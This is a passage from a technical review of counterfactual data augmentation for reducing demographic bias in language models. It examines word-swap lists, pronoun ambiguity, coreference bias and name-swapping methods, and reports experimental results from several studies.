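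More entries also mean more false matches. "Banks" is a surname on their list, so "Banks raised their interest rates" (a constructed example) could become a sentence about somebody called Vazquez. Their mapping could also replace "latino" and "latina" with words for other groups, but not the reverse. Those two words mark gender as well as ethnicity, so a correct replacement would have to account for both.

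Gupta and colleagues' method reduced racial bias in the text their models produced, but by less than it reduced gender bias. They checked 500 gender-swapped texts and found mistakes in 22 (4.4%). They give no such count for race, so it is unclear how much bad swaps contributed to the smaller reduction.

### Religious words that have to change together

Lohia gives the example "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church." A program that changes only one word may put a statue of Vishnu in a church or a statue of Christ in a temple. Both sentences are grammatical, so a grammar check won't find the mistake. The program needs information on which figures, buildings and books belong together.

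Lohia's solution is to replace several protected terms at once, in various combinations, and then use a grammar checker and language models to remove unrealistic results. In a set of online comments, swapping one word at a time changed the classifier's output for at least one version of 1.93% of the comments mentioning religion. With combinations, the figure was 2.33%. It could not have been lower than 1.93%, because the second set of versions includes all the single-word swaps. The increase shows that some unfair outputs appear only when several words change, but not that the new sentences were realistic.

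Some of Lohia's entries replace a religious word with its opposite instead of a word from another religion. "God" becomes "devil" and "holy" becomes "unholy", which reverses the meaning of a sentence and could justify a different verdict. "Church" can become "temple", but a temple may be Hindu, Buddhist or Jewish. Saravanan and colleagues point out that "temple" can also mean part of the head.

Xie and Lukasiewicz avoid mismatched words by choosing replacements for whole groups. In the made-up sentence "The rabbi and the imam met at the synagogue," replacing each word independently might turn both "rabbi" and "imam" into "priest", or turn "rabbi" into "priest" and "synagogue" into "mosque". Instead, they replace all the words for one group with words for the same new group, and never replace two groups with the same one. For example, they could replace Jewish words with Christian ones and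 Muslim words with Jewish ones, giving "The priest and the rabbi met at the church."

If a sentence mentions $n$ of $k$ groups, the number of possible new versions under this rule is

$$\frac{k!}{(k-n)!} - 1.$$

A sentence that mentions two religions from a list of three has 5 other versions with the religions swapped, and with a list of seven it has 41. Xie and Lukasiewicz keep the amount of training data manageable by sampling two versions of each sentence.

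### The words for sexual orientation

Sexual orientation has the shortest lists. Basu and colleagues used only "gay" and "straight". These words can be swapped in a sentence that simply describes someone, but they are far from equivalent in other uses. "Straight" also describes lines and roads, and "gay" has a history as an insult that "straight" does not share. Suppose a teenager writes "That film is so gay". The swap gives "That film is so straight", which is no longer an insult and hardly makes sense.

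*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which repeats an earlier test of hate speech detectors, suggests that this history may still affect detectors. Perspective, a widely used detector, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 that were not. The original test did not find this pattern, so the explanation is uncertain.

Slurs make the problem worse, for race as well as sexual orientation, because a slur against one group may have no close equivalent for another. HateCheck has 132 templates that mention a group but do not exist in the same form for all seven groups. Of these, 81 involve slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. Wang and Song examined harmless sentences that models had wrongly flagged and found that many of the apparent differences between groups came from these templates. For example, GLM flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people,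 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs. A method that only swaps words with a clear counterpart never trains on such cases.

### Do shorter lists give worse results?

Xie and Lukasiewicz trained two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on swapped text from Wikipedia. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, so 50 is ideal. Their best method for gender improved BERT's gender score from 57.3 to 51.7 and its race score from 62.3 to 57.2, but worsened its religion score from 62.9 to 68.0. GPT-2 improved on gender, got slightly worse on race and hardly changed on religion.

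They suggest that the lists for race and religion were too short and contained too many ambiguous words. In support of this, a method that uses a written description of the bias instead of a word list lowered BERT's religion score to 56.2. However, the religion test had only 105 sentence pairs, compared with 262 for gender, so its scores are less reliable.

Saravanan and colleagues found a different pattern using their own lists and training method. On a second test, StereoSet, BERT's scores ended at 50.8 for race and 50.4 for religion, both closer to 50 than its 53.3 for gender. Their race list had only ten sets, so a short list does not always give a poor score. But on the test described above, the same model's race score got worse, from 62.3 to 65.2. The model also became worse at choosing sensible words over unrelated ones. We can't tell from these results which category is hardest, because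 the methods and tests differ along with the lists.

Gender is the hardest of the four to list in English, because the list must cover so many kinds of word and its most common entries are pronouns. However, most of those words have a recognisable counterpart, and the 4.4% error rate that Gupta and colleagues found suggests that a careful list can get most sentences right. The labels for race take a few minutes to write down, but they miss much of what reveals race in ordinary text and match many unrelated phrases. Religion has clearer vocabulary, but its words must change in coordinated sets, and each added religion multiplies the combinations. The list for sexual orientation is short, but "gay" and "straight" are not used in the same ways, and adding more words would not fix that.

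## Which gendered words have no single counterpart?

"She" always becomes "he", but "her" can become "him" or "his", and "his" can become "her" or "hers". Monarch and Morrison (2020), in *Detecting Independent Pronoun Bias with Partially-Synthetic Data Generation*, set out the forms in a table much like this one:

| Role in the sentence | Example | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "___ called" | she | he |
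| Object | "I called ___" | her | him |
| Possessive before a noun | "___ coat" | her | his |
| Possessive on its own | "the coat is ___" | hers | his |

"Her" can be an object, like "him", or a possessive, like "his", while "his" can correspond to either "her" or "hers". A table that gives each word only one counterpart will therefore make mistakes both when changing female words to male and when changing male words to female.

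The correct swap for the constructed sentence "Her manager gave her his notes; the choice was hers" is "His manager gave him her notes; the choice was his". A dictionary that pairs "her" with "his" produces "His manager gave his her notes; the choice was hers". The list of words to flip in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) pairs "her" with "him" and has no entry for "his", so it produces "Him manager gave him his notes; the choice was hers". Neither dictionary changes the last word, because neither includes "hers".

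Some lists include several pairs for the same word. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) pairs "her" with both "him" and "his", and *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) has him/her, his/her and his/hers. This causes no difficulty when a program only compares the vectors of paired words, since it can compare "her" with any number of words, but a program that rewrites text has to choose one replacement.

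Lu and colleagues make that choice with part-of-speech tags, as in the "her teacher was proud of her" example. Their rule turns the constructed sentence into "His manager gave him her notes; the choice was hers", where only the last word is wrong. Neither their printed list nor their rule includes "hers". An entry would be easy to add, because "hers" always becomes "his".

The opposite direction is harder. "The choice was his" should become "The choice was hers", but Lu and colleagues turn every "his" into "her", which gives "The choice was her". To choose the right word, a program must also determine whether "his" modifies a following noun.

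### Taggers that missed "hers"

Monarch and Morrison found that the major taggers and parsers (the programs that work out a sentence's grammar and supply these tags) had failed for 20 years to recognise "hers" and "theirs" as pronouns. The programs recognised "his" but labelled the other two as adjectives or nouns. More than a dozen systems had the fault, including some from Amazon and Google.

Part of the cause is the irregularity in the table. "His" appears before a noun very often in training data, and a parser can apply what it learns there to "his" on its own because the spelling is the same. "Hers" is spelled differently from "her" and is much rarer, so the parser has less to learn from. The problem is fairly easy to fix because "hers" has only one use, and Monarch and Morrison released a small set of example sentences for this purpose.

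The fault affects a swap only if the program relies on the tags. A program that looks up "hers" by its spelling will replace it regardless of its tag. A program that first checks whether the word is tagged as a pronoun will skip "The choice was hers" but still change "The choice was his". The training data would then gain swapped copies of sentences with "his" but not of those with "hers".

Monarch and Morrison also had BERT fill the gap in thousands of sentences such as "the camera is ___". For 103 of the 104 things tested, BERT ranked "his" above "hers" and "theirs". For 92 of them, the preference for "his" was clearly stronger than any they measured in the training text. They suggest marking the two uses of "his" as different words in the training data, so that the common use does not inflate the probability of the rare one.

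Newer work uses a language model to make the choice. In *Matriarchy Classics*, Draelos (2026) swapped the gendered words in two novels, *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*. Rules replace each "her" with the marker "him/his" and each "his" with "her/hers". A language model then picks one of the two forms in each marker. The program inserts the chosen forms, so the model cannot change any other word.

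A final check tests whether each answer is one of the allowed forms. It flagged 4 pronoun errors in the 3,407 sentences of *Gatsby* and none in the 7,104 of *Pride and Prejudice*. But it cannot detect a wrong choice between two allowed forms. "Daisy put her arm through his abruptly" became "David put his arm through her abruptly", which Draelos corrected by hand. Draelos read all of *Gatsby* but only long excerpts of *Pride and Prejudice*, so similar mistakes may remain there.

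*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, gives the model more freedom. It prompts the model to exchange "he/his/him" with "she/her" and keep the medical content as written. The prompt lists three masculine forms but only two feminine ones, omitting "hers", so the model has to work out how to match them.

### Doubtful pairs in the 2018 list

Lu and colleagues chose their pairs of gendered words by hand. The words in most pairs, such as "brother" and "sister" or "waiter" and "waitress", differ only in gender, but others also differ in other ways, and the effect of swapping them depends on the kind of difference.

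The list pairs "governor" with "matron", but a governor may run a state, while a matron usually supervises nurses or the domestic side of a school. Swapping the words turns "The governor signed the budget" (a constructed example) into "The matron signed the budget". The list also pairs "tutors" with "governesses". A governess teaches children in a private home, but tutors work in many places and can be women, so the word did not need a counterpart. The list includes only the plurals of this pair, so a text could have "governesses" in one sentence and an unchanged "tutor" in the next.

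"Bachelor" and "spinster" both describe an unmarried adult, but "spinster" suggests someone old and unwanted. Swapping them would turn "the city's most eligible bachelor" into "the city's most eligible spinster". One argument for keeping the pair is that the contempt in "spinster" is itself a bias, which training a model to treat the two words alike might weaken. But few writers today would call a single woman a spinster, so the swap also replaces an ordinary word with an unusual one. *GKnow*, from May 2026, still includes the pair. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) pairs "bachelor" with "maiden", which avoids the insult but suggests a young woman.

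"Mrs." implies that a woman is married, but "Mr." does not indicate whether a man is. Swapping them turns "Mr. Lee has never married" (constructed) into "Mrs. Lee has never married", which is close to a contradiction. Demir and colleagues pair "Mr." with "Ms.", which does not indicate marital status. However, "Mrs." and "Miss" also need a masculine counterpart, and if all three become "Mr.", a second swap cannot reliably restore the original title. In Draelos's version of *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr. Bennet becomes Mrs. Bennet but Mr. Darcy becomes Ms. Daphne. This choice depends on Mr. Bennet being married and Mr. Darcy being unmarried, information that a list of words does not contain.

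Differences in frequency are easier to overlook. The list pairs "manager" with "manageress", "poet" with "poetess" and "millionaire" with "millionairess". The feminine words are rare, and people also use "manager", "poet" and "millionaire" for women. Swapping the pairs would therefore turn "She is the manager" into "He is the manageress".

Such pairs can also preserve the associations that the method is supposed to remove. Suppose a corpus contains "He is a millionaire" 90 times and "She is a millionaire" 10 times. If the list pairs "millionaire" with "millionairess", CDA adds "She is a millionairess" 90 times and "He is a millionairess" 10 times, so "millionaire" still appears with "he" nine times out of ten. Without that pair, CDA would add "She is a millionaire" 90 times and "He is a millionaire" 10 times, and each sentence would appear 100 times in all.

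Draelos swaps one such word in only one direction. "Mayoress" becomes "mayor", but "mayor" is left unchanged, since a modern reader would find "mayoress" stranger than "mayor" used for a woman. A one-way swap also suits CDA, although it can't be reversed.

A list can also give a word's singular and plural different counterparts. The 2018 list pairs "gentleman" with "lady" but "lords" with "ladies", and it has no entry for "gentlemen", so "Ladies and gentlemen" would become "Lords and gentlemen". Draelos avoids this by writing out every singular, plural and possessive form, which takes more than 930 entries.

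### One word with several counterparts

"Lady" has no single counterpart. In the list of 94 pairs that Shrestha and colleagues adapted from earlier work, it is paired with "lord", "fella" and "gentleman". "Mistress" is paired with both "master" and "paramour", and "nun" with both "priest" and "monk". "Priest" is also paired with "priestess".

Shrestha and colleagues use the words to fill templates, such as "my father is a cautious person", and compare a model's scores for men and women, so they never have to decide what "lady" should become in a particular text. A swapping program has to replace "lady" with one word, and the best choice depends on the sentence. "Lord" might suit a historical novel, and "gentleman" a notice about lost property. If the program chose at random among "lord", "gentleman" and "fella", a "fella" that had been swapped to "lady" would return to "fella" only one time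 in three.

When a word has no close equivalent, different lists may pair it with different words. *GKnow* pairs "nymph" with "swain", a young country lover, while Draelos pairs it with "satyr", a half-goat creature. Draelos also turns "chambermaid" into "manservant", and says that neither match is exact. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023), which expanded the 218 seed words of 2016 to 685 terms, likewise warns that some mappings are not definite and that people could dispute whether some of the words belong on the list.

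Some problems with word lists are simple errors rather than matters of judgement. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* lists "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. A swap would still work, because it exchanges the two words whichever column they are in. But a program that used the columns to count references to men and women would count "wife" as a reference to a man and "husband" as a reference to a woman.

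### Words with other meanings

Swapping even a good pair produces errors when the word doesn't refer to a person. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, applied the swapping method of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, which builds on the 2018 list, to short biographies. In one, "received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Biographies often mention degrees, so such errors are unlikely to be rare.

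In a second biography, which described Laura "teaching herself some Python", the program changed her name to Anthony but left "herself" unchanged. Tokpo and Calders point out that "herself" and "himself" were not in the dictionary, and they conclude that a trained model should do the swapping instead.

The 2018 list also pairs "boars" with "sows", "daddies" with "mummies" and "sire" with "dam", which can cause the same kind of mistake. In constructed examples, "She sows wheat" becomes "He boars wheat", "The museum has three mummies" becomes "The museum has three daddies", and a dam across a river becomes a sire. Görge and colleagues criticise inherited lists for including animal terms such as "cow" and "bull", which do not name groups of people. The list in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* pairs "brave" with "squaw". "Squaw" is widely considered a slur, and "brave" is usually an adjective,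 so "a brave firefighter" could become "a squaw firefighter".

Part-of-speech tags can prevent some of these errors. They distinguish "sows" as a verb from "sows" as a noun, and "brave" as an adjective from "brave" as a noun. They do not help with "bachelor", "mummies" or "dam", which are nouns in both senses.

Capital letters are another clue. Draelos changes "Count" to "Countess" and "Miss" to "Mister" only when they begin with a capital, so that "I miss you terribly" does not become "I mister you terribly". But the first word of a sentence is also capitalized, so "Count the apples" (a constructed example) would still become "Countess the apples". Degree names are capitalized too, so the rule would not have prevented the error with "Bachelor of Accountancy".

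### The rules of Demir and colleagues

In October 2026, Demir and colleagues published a swap that uses neither a tagger nor a language model. It had to run on every answer a model produced during training. Calling a language model each time would have been expensive and might have introduced other demographic changes.

Their program replaces whole words from a fixed list and keeps their capitalization. It makes all the replacements in one pass, so each word changes only once and "men and women" becomes "women and men". With two passes, changing every "men" to "women" would give "women and women", and then changing every "women" to "men" would give "men and men".

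For pronouns, the program looks at the neighbouring words. It changes "her" to "him" if the previous word is a verb like "gave" or the next word is one like "tomorrow". Otherwise it chooses "his". This correctly turns "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" into "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it". The rules also handle the possessive on its own, changing "The idea was his alone" to "The idea was hers alone". On the constructed sentence about the manager's notes, the rules as described give the right answer throughout.

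The program skips quotations, computer code, web addresses, email addresses and fixed phrases such as "Black Friday". Skipping quotations avoids changing what somebody said, but it can leave two genders in one text. In one example, "he wrote" becomes "she wrote", while the quoted words "my father was a man of few words" stay the same.

Demir and colleagues say that applying the swap twice restores the original, because each pronoun rule depends only on the surrounding words, so the reverse swap uses the same rule. But a rule can still choose the wrong pronoun. If the notes in the constructed sentence "I gave her notes to the manager" belong to her, the correct swap is "I gave his notes to the manager". Because "her" comes after "gave", the rule instead produces "I gave him notes to the manager", which means that he receives the notes. A grammar check would not catch this error, because the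 new sentence is grammatical.

A second swap turns "him" back into "her" and restores the original, so the sentence passes the reversibility test even though the first swap was wrong. The masculine version, "I gave his notes to the manager", correctly becomes "I gave her notes to the manager", but a second swap yields "I gave him notes to the manager" instead of the original. Two swaps are therefore certain to restore a text only where the neighbouring words show which form is correct.

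Demir and colleagues warn that their pronoun rules can fail on rare constructions where the neighbouring words do not show which pronoun is correct. How rare these are depends on the text and on which verbs the rule includes. If it includes "sent", "She sent her application to the university" becomes "He sent him application to the university", and sentences like the original are common in advice about jobs and study. Their method compares a reward model's scores for original and swapped answers, so a faulty swap could lower one score, and the gap could be mistaken for a difference between the genders.

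The paper also acknowledges that, besides leaving names and indirect clues unchanged, the program swaps every listed word in an answer, including words for people other than the person the question is about. If a woman asks for advice about her father, the swapped answer may discuss a man's mother.

### What word-sense disambiguation adds

Word-sense disambiguation means working out which meaning a word has in a sentence. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, used it to find references to social groups in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. They wrote a short definition for each of 97 keywords, such as "female", "blind" and "Christian". For "female", the definition is "a person of female gender". A program then checks whether the keyword has that meaning in a given sentence. It should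 accept "the youngest certified female yoga instructor" and reject "female fireflies".

They wrote their own definitions because WordNet, the usual source, does not separate the senses they needed, such as "Asian" in "Asian visitors" and in "Asian cuisine". They had a large language model label 1,000 sentences for each keyword, then trained a smaller model on those labels so that it could process large amounts of text efficiently.

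The two models agreed moderately well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Udagawa and colleagues also had people label sentences for a few keywords. Agreement among the people, and between the people and the models, ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. The program is therefore about as consistent as a human reader on those keywords, but human readers often disagree. Udagawa and colleagues say the program still struggles with several keywords and that some sentences may be ambiguous even to people.

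They did not use the program to swap words, and their keywords do not include "bachelor" or "master". The same approach could still help before a swap. Given the definition "an unmarried man", a program could change "bachelor" only where it refers to a person and leave "bachelor's degree" alone. It would need a definition and training sentences for each ambiguous word. Covering all 124 pairs in the 2018 list at 1,000 sentences per word would take about a quarter of a million labelled sentences, although words such as "niece" hardly need the check.

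Disambiguation can help a program determine whether to replace a word, but it does not supply a better replacement. In the constructed sentence "My uncle is a bachelor," "bachelor" means an unmarried man, so the program would still replace it with "spinster," the counterpart listed in the table.

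## When must several words change together, and do names belong on the list?

A text usually refers to a person more than once, so changing the person's gender usually means changing several words. The 2018 table of Lu and colleagues has no first names, so swapping with it turned Elizabeth, "she" and "the queen" into Elizabeth, "he" and "the king". A swap should therefore change either every gendered expression in a person's coreference chain or none of them.

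### The proper-noun veto

Lu and colleagues chose to change none if the chain contains a proper noun, such as "Elizabeth". Their program swaps the words in other chains as usual. A constructed sentence about two people shows the effect:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Queen Elizabeth thanked her nurse, who said his wife was ill. |
| Every listed word swapped | King Elizabeth thanked his nurse, who said her husband was ill. |
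| Swapped with the veto | Queen Elizabeth thanked her nurse, who said her husband was ill. |

The original has one chain for the Queen ("Queen Elizabeth" and "her") and another for the nurse ("her nurse", "who" and "his"). Only the Queen's chain contains a proper noun, so the veto leaves "Queen" and the "her" in "her nurse" unchanged, while "his wife" becomes "her husband".

The veto gets rid of "King Elizabeth" but makes the sentence ambiguous. In the original, "his" can only refer to the nurse, because the Queen is a woman. In the last version both people are women, so the husband could be either's. Swapping only one person's gender gives both people the same gender, while swapping every word keeps their genders different, so the pronouns still tell them apart.

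If the sentence comes from coreference training data, the swapped copy keeps the original label, which links the second "her" to the nurse. The model then learns to give a definite answer where the text is ambiguous. Gender cues help resolve pronouns, so *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* (2018) removes them, along with number cues, to make the task harder.

The veto also reduces coverage, the share of references to a group that the method swaps. Lu and colleagues do not report how many words it leaves unswapped, but news and encyclopedia articles are largely about people identified by name. In their language model, swapping with the veto reduced bias only about half as much as swapping everything.

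Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that the veto can even strengthen a bias. Their example is a text about Tom in which "he" is a successful executive. CDA adds a copy of the text, but the veto keeps "he" in the copy, so the corpus now links "he" with "executive" twice.

A simple count shows when this happens. Among the sentences that link a pronoun with "executive", let $m_n$ be the number about men with names and $m_u$ the number about unnamed men, with $w_n$ and $w_u$ for women. CDA with the veto copies the sentences about named people unchanged and swaps the others, which gives

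$$\text{he: } 2m_n + m_u + w_u \qquad \text{she: } 2w_n + w_u + m_u.$$

The difference is $2(m_n - w_n)$. The imbalance among unnamed people has disappeared, and the imbalance among named people has doubled.

Suppose there are 80 sentences about named men, 10 about unnamed men, and 5 each about named and unnamed women. Before augmentation, 90 sentences use "he" and 10 use "she". Afterwards, 175 use "he" and 25 use "she". The gap has grown from 80 sentences to 150, but the ratio has fallen from 9:1 to 7:1. A model that learns from relative frequencies would become slightly less biased, so "strengthen" is too strong for this case. The ratio gets worse only if women outnumber men among the unnamed executives. But most of the bias remains, because most of the sentences are about people with names.

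### Who finds the chains?

Lu and colleagues trained their coreference systems on a corpus with labeled chains. Ordinary text has no such labels, so a program has to find the chains first. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used CoreNLP, Stanford's language-processing toolkit, to find them when they tested the veto on Wikipedia.

This makes the method partly circular. It relies on coreference software to remove gender bias, and in 2018 two groups of researchers showed that such software was itself biased. One of their papers, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), uses 120 sentence templates about 60 occupations. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". "She" must refer to the paramedic, as would "he" or "they" in its place. Crowd workers gave the intended answers 94.9% of the time.

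The software did much worse. Changing "she" to "he" changed the answer in 68% of sentence pairs for a rule-based system, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one. In one example, CoreNLP's rule-based program linked a male or neutral pronoun to "the surgeon" but did not link the female one. (Hall Maudslay and colleagues used CoreNLP's statistical program, which Rudinger and colleagues did not test.)

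The systems also exaggerated real differences between occupations. Women made up 38.5% of managers in the United States, but only about 5% of the mentions of "manager" in a large collection of web news referred to women. In the tests, none of the three systems linked a female pronoun to a manager.

Errors like these would make the veto fail mainly on sentences that go against a stereotype, which are the ones a mitigation method most needs. One constructed example is "Dr. Lopez, the surgeon, was late because she missed the train." If the software fails to link "she" to the surgeon, the veto does not apply, and the swap produces a "he" in a text that may elsewhere call Dr. Lopez a woman. If the sentence has "he" instead, the software is more likely to find the link and leave the pronoun alone.

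The other group, Zhao and colleagues, built WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Three coreference systems scored an average of 21.1 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on those that contradict them. But both tests deliberately use sentences with few other clues about whom a pronoun refers to. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary passages from the OntoNotes corpus, the scores of the two systems they tested fell by only 0.5 and 1.0 points. The circularity is therefore a real problem, but probably a smaller one in ordinary text than in these tests.

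### How newer models do

Some newer models still depend on stereotypes to resolve pronouns. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 on WinoBias sentences, asking which of two people the pronoun referred to. It also tested them on sentences with the kinds of mistakes English learners make. The table shows how much more accurate each model was on stereotypical sentences, in percentage points.

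| Model | Correct English | Errors in about 20% of words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| Mistral 3.2, 24 billion | 16.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 6.7 | 10.4 |

Within the Qwen family, larger models were less biased. The errors widened the gap for every model, so a coreference step that works well on edited news may be more biased on forum posts or student essays. The figures are not directly comparable with the 2018 figures, because the older systems also had to identify the people in the sentence.

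Stereotype is only one thing that can mislead a model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies texts in which, for example, a technician uses the pronoun "they", the next sentence is about a customer who uses "she", and the model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. "They" is correct, "he" fits the stereotype of a technician, and "she" is the most recent pronoun.

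Trinley and colleagues tested what drives the choice by copying parts of a model's internal vectors from one text into another and checking whether the pronoun changed. They found traces of all three influences, and a combination of them predicted between 91% and 99.5% of the models' choices. The correct link between person and pronoun therefore exists inside these models, but it competes with the other two influences.

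*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) also reports that a pronoun for one person in an earlier sentence affects which pronoun models choose for another person. A swap creates texts like this when it changes the words that refer to one person but not those that refer to the other.

Other personal details matter too. In *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) added words that have no bearing on whom the pronoun refers to, such as "young", "Muslim" and "transgender", before the occupations in WinoBias. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave the right person minus the probability it gave the wrong one. Average confidence differed by as much as 40% between groups, and the models were least certain about people such as transgender women in jobs historically dominated by men. Even "White"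 and "cisgender" lowered confidence, so part of the effect may come from making a familiar test sentence unfamiliar.

There is less evidence about the strongest models. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models on whether they assign stereotyped phrases to a man or a woman, which is a different task from coreference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 went against masculine stereotypes about as often as feminine ones. But a model that always followed both kinds of stereotype would also show no difference between them, so this result does not establish that either model would find coreference chains without bias.

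### Adding first names to the list

Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed swapping first names as well, so that the veto is no longer needed. If the list pairs Elizabeth with William, for instance, the sentence about the nurse becomes "King William thanked his nurse, who said her husband was ill." Everyone changes gender together, so the names and pronouns agree and it is still clear whose husband is ill, without the program having to find any chains.

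Names are hard to pair because a name has no natural counterpart in the way that "mother" has "father". The method, called the names intervention, starts from a US Social Security Administration list of first names, which gives the number of boys and girls born since 1880 with each name. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender.

They then placed each name on a plot. One axis shows how often the name is used for the gender that has it more often, and the other shows how often it is used for the other gender. A name's position therefore reflects both its frequency and how strongly it indicates gender. Taylor, for example, is much less specific to one gender than John.

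The program needs to match names on both properties. If it matched names by frequency alone, it might pair Taylor with John. A text about a man named Taylor could then become a text about John with female pronouns. If it matched only by how strongly names indicate gender, it might pair James, a very common name, with Sybil, a rare one. Sybil would then appear in all the contexts where James used to appear and in few others, so the name would become a new sign of male contexts.

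Finally, the program matches the two sets of names so that the paired names are as close together on the plot as possible overall. This is a bipartite matching problem, meaning that every pair takes one member from each of two sets. If $x_a$ is the position of name $a$, the program looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of men's names with women's names that minimises

$$\sum_{a} \lVert x_a - x_{\pi(a)} \rVert.$$

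The program pairs names using the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from 1955 that finds the pairing with the lowest total distance. Pairing the closest names first can give a higher total. In a made-up example, Adam is at distance 1 from Clara and 2 from Dora, while Ben is at distance 2 from Clara and 5 from Dora. Pairing Adam with Clara first leaves Ben with Dora, for a total of 6. Pairing Adam with Dora and Ben with Clara gives a total of 4.

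The name pairs stay fixed for the whole corpus, and each name appears in only one pair, so a second swap restores the original names. Adding them expands the list from 124 pairs to more than 2,600. Some names are also ordinary words, such as "Rose", "Amber" and "Mark", so another program first checks whether the word is being used as a name.

### What the names changed

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word vectors on Wikipedia and on the Gigaword news corpus with several versions of the swap. The table shows how strongly the vectors associated men with mathematics or science and women with the arts. Zero means no association, and a negative number means the opposite association.

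| Method | Gigaword, maths | Gigaword, science | Wikipedia, maths | Wikipedia, science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No mitigation | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| CDA, every listed word | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDA with the veto | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| CDA with names | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |

In the Gigaword columns, the veto appears to make swapping less effective. Swapping every listed word roughly halved the association with mathematics, but with the veto most of it remained. The version with the veto also used grammatical tags to choose between "him" and "his", but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Adding names had a much larger effect than either version. On Wikipedia the differences were smaller, and adding names had no effect on the association with science.

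The names intervention was most successful against indirect bias, an association between two words that do not mark gender. For example, "football" and "business" might have similar vectors only because both often occur near words for men. To measure indirect bias, Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before mitigation and the 500 that leaned most strongly female. After mitigation, they used a clustering program to group the words by their vectors, without gender labels, and scored how well the groups matched the original male and female halves, with 1 for a perfect match.

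Without mitigation, the score was close to 1 in both corpora. When the method included names and swapped documents at random instead of copying them, the score fell to 0.420 on Gigaword and 0.609 on Wikipedia, reductions of 58% and 39%, or 49% on average. Both this version and ordinary CDA with names scored significantly lower than every other method in the comparison.

The names seem to help because swapping them changes the contexts used to train the vectors, and not only because they make the list longer. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues also gave the 5,000 names to the 2016 method of debiasing vectors, the score fell by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia.

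The vectors still contained a good deal of information about gender, however. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the words most biased before mitigation predicted the direction in which another 4,000 had been biased, with 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia. Results were also less encouraging on a third test, which measures the association of men with careers and women with family. The test represents gender by first names such as John and Amy, so swapping names should have helped most here, but on Gigaword the association only fell from 1.74 to 1.45.

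### Swapping names or hiding them

Another way to avoid "Elizabeth ... he" is to hide the names. Zhao and colleagues replaced names with codes and swapped the gendered words, so "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". This needs neither coreference software nor a list of names, but the model then trains on text without names. Hiding names alone lowered the neural coreference system's score on ordinary text from 67.7 to 66.4.

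*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. Its test had to change only gender, so it uses passages from works of fiction, 1,575 in all, and each passage has exactly two men's names and two women's names. In one passage, Tom tries to talk to Julia, who prefers Herbert, and later Maria teases him about it. The task is to work out which man the final "he" or "him" refers to.

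Xie and colleagues made three more versions of each passage. In one, the two men exchange names and so do the two women. In the other two, the men take the women's names and the women take the men's, and all the gendered words change to match. Three crowd workers marked the correct answer for every version. Xie and colleagues discarded any set whose four versions did not all get the same answer, as well as passages about real people and any that had become implausible. This left 1,002 sets of four.

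This design separates the effect of gender from the effect of the names. Let $I_{\text{within}}$ be how often a model is right about one version and wrong about another when only the names have changed, and $I_{\text{across}}$ how often this happens when the genders have changed too. The measure of gender bias is

$$\Delta I = I_{\text{across}} - I_{\text{within}}.$$

Comparing accuracy on men and women can miss bias. A model might get only the male versions right in one set and only the female versions right in the next. It would then be equally accurate for both genders, even though changing the gender changed its answer each time.

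The table shows $\Delta I$, in percentage points, for four coreference systems built on older language models. Both mitigation methods also swapped the gendered words.

| Model | No mitigation | Names hidden | Names swapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-base | 4.79 | 2.30 | 1.85 |
| BERT-large | 2.30 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| SpanBERT-base | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.25 |
| SpanBERT-large | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.15 |

Swapping names worked better than hiding them for all four models, though the advantage was less than half a point for the two BERT models. After name swapping, only BERT-base still had a statistically significant bias, whereas all four models did when names were hidden.

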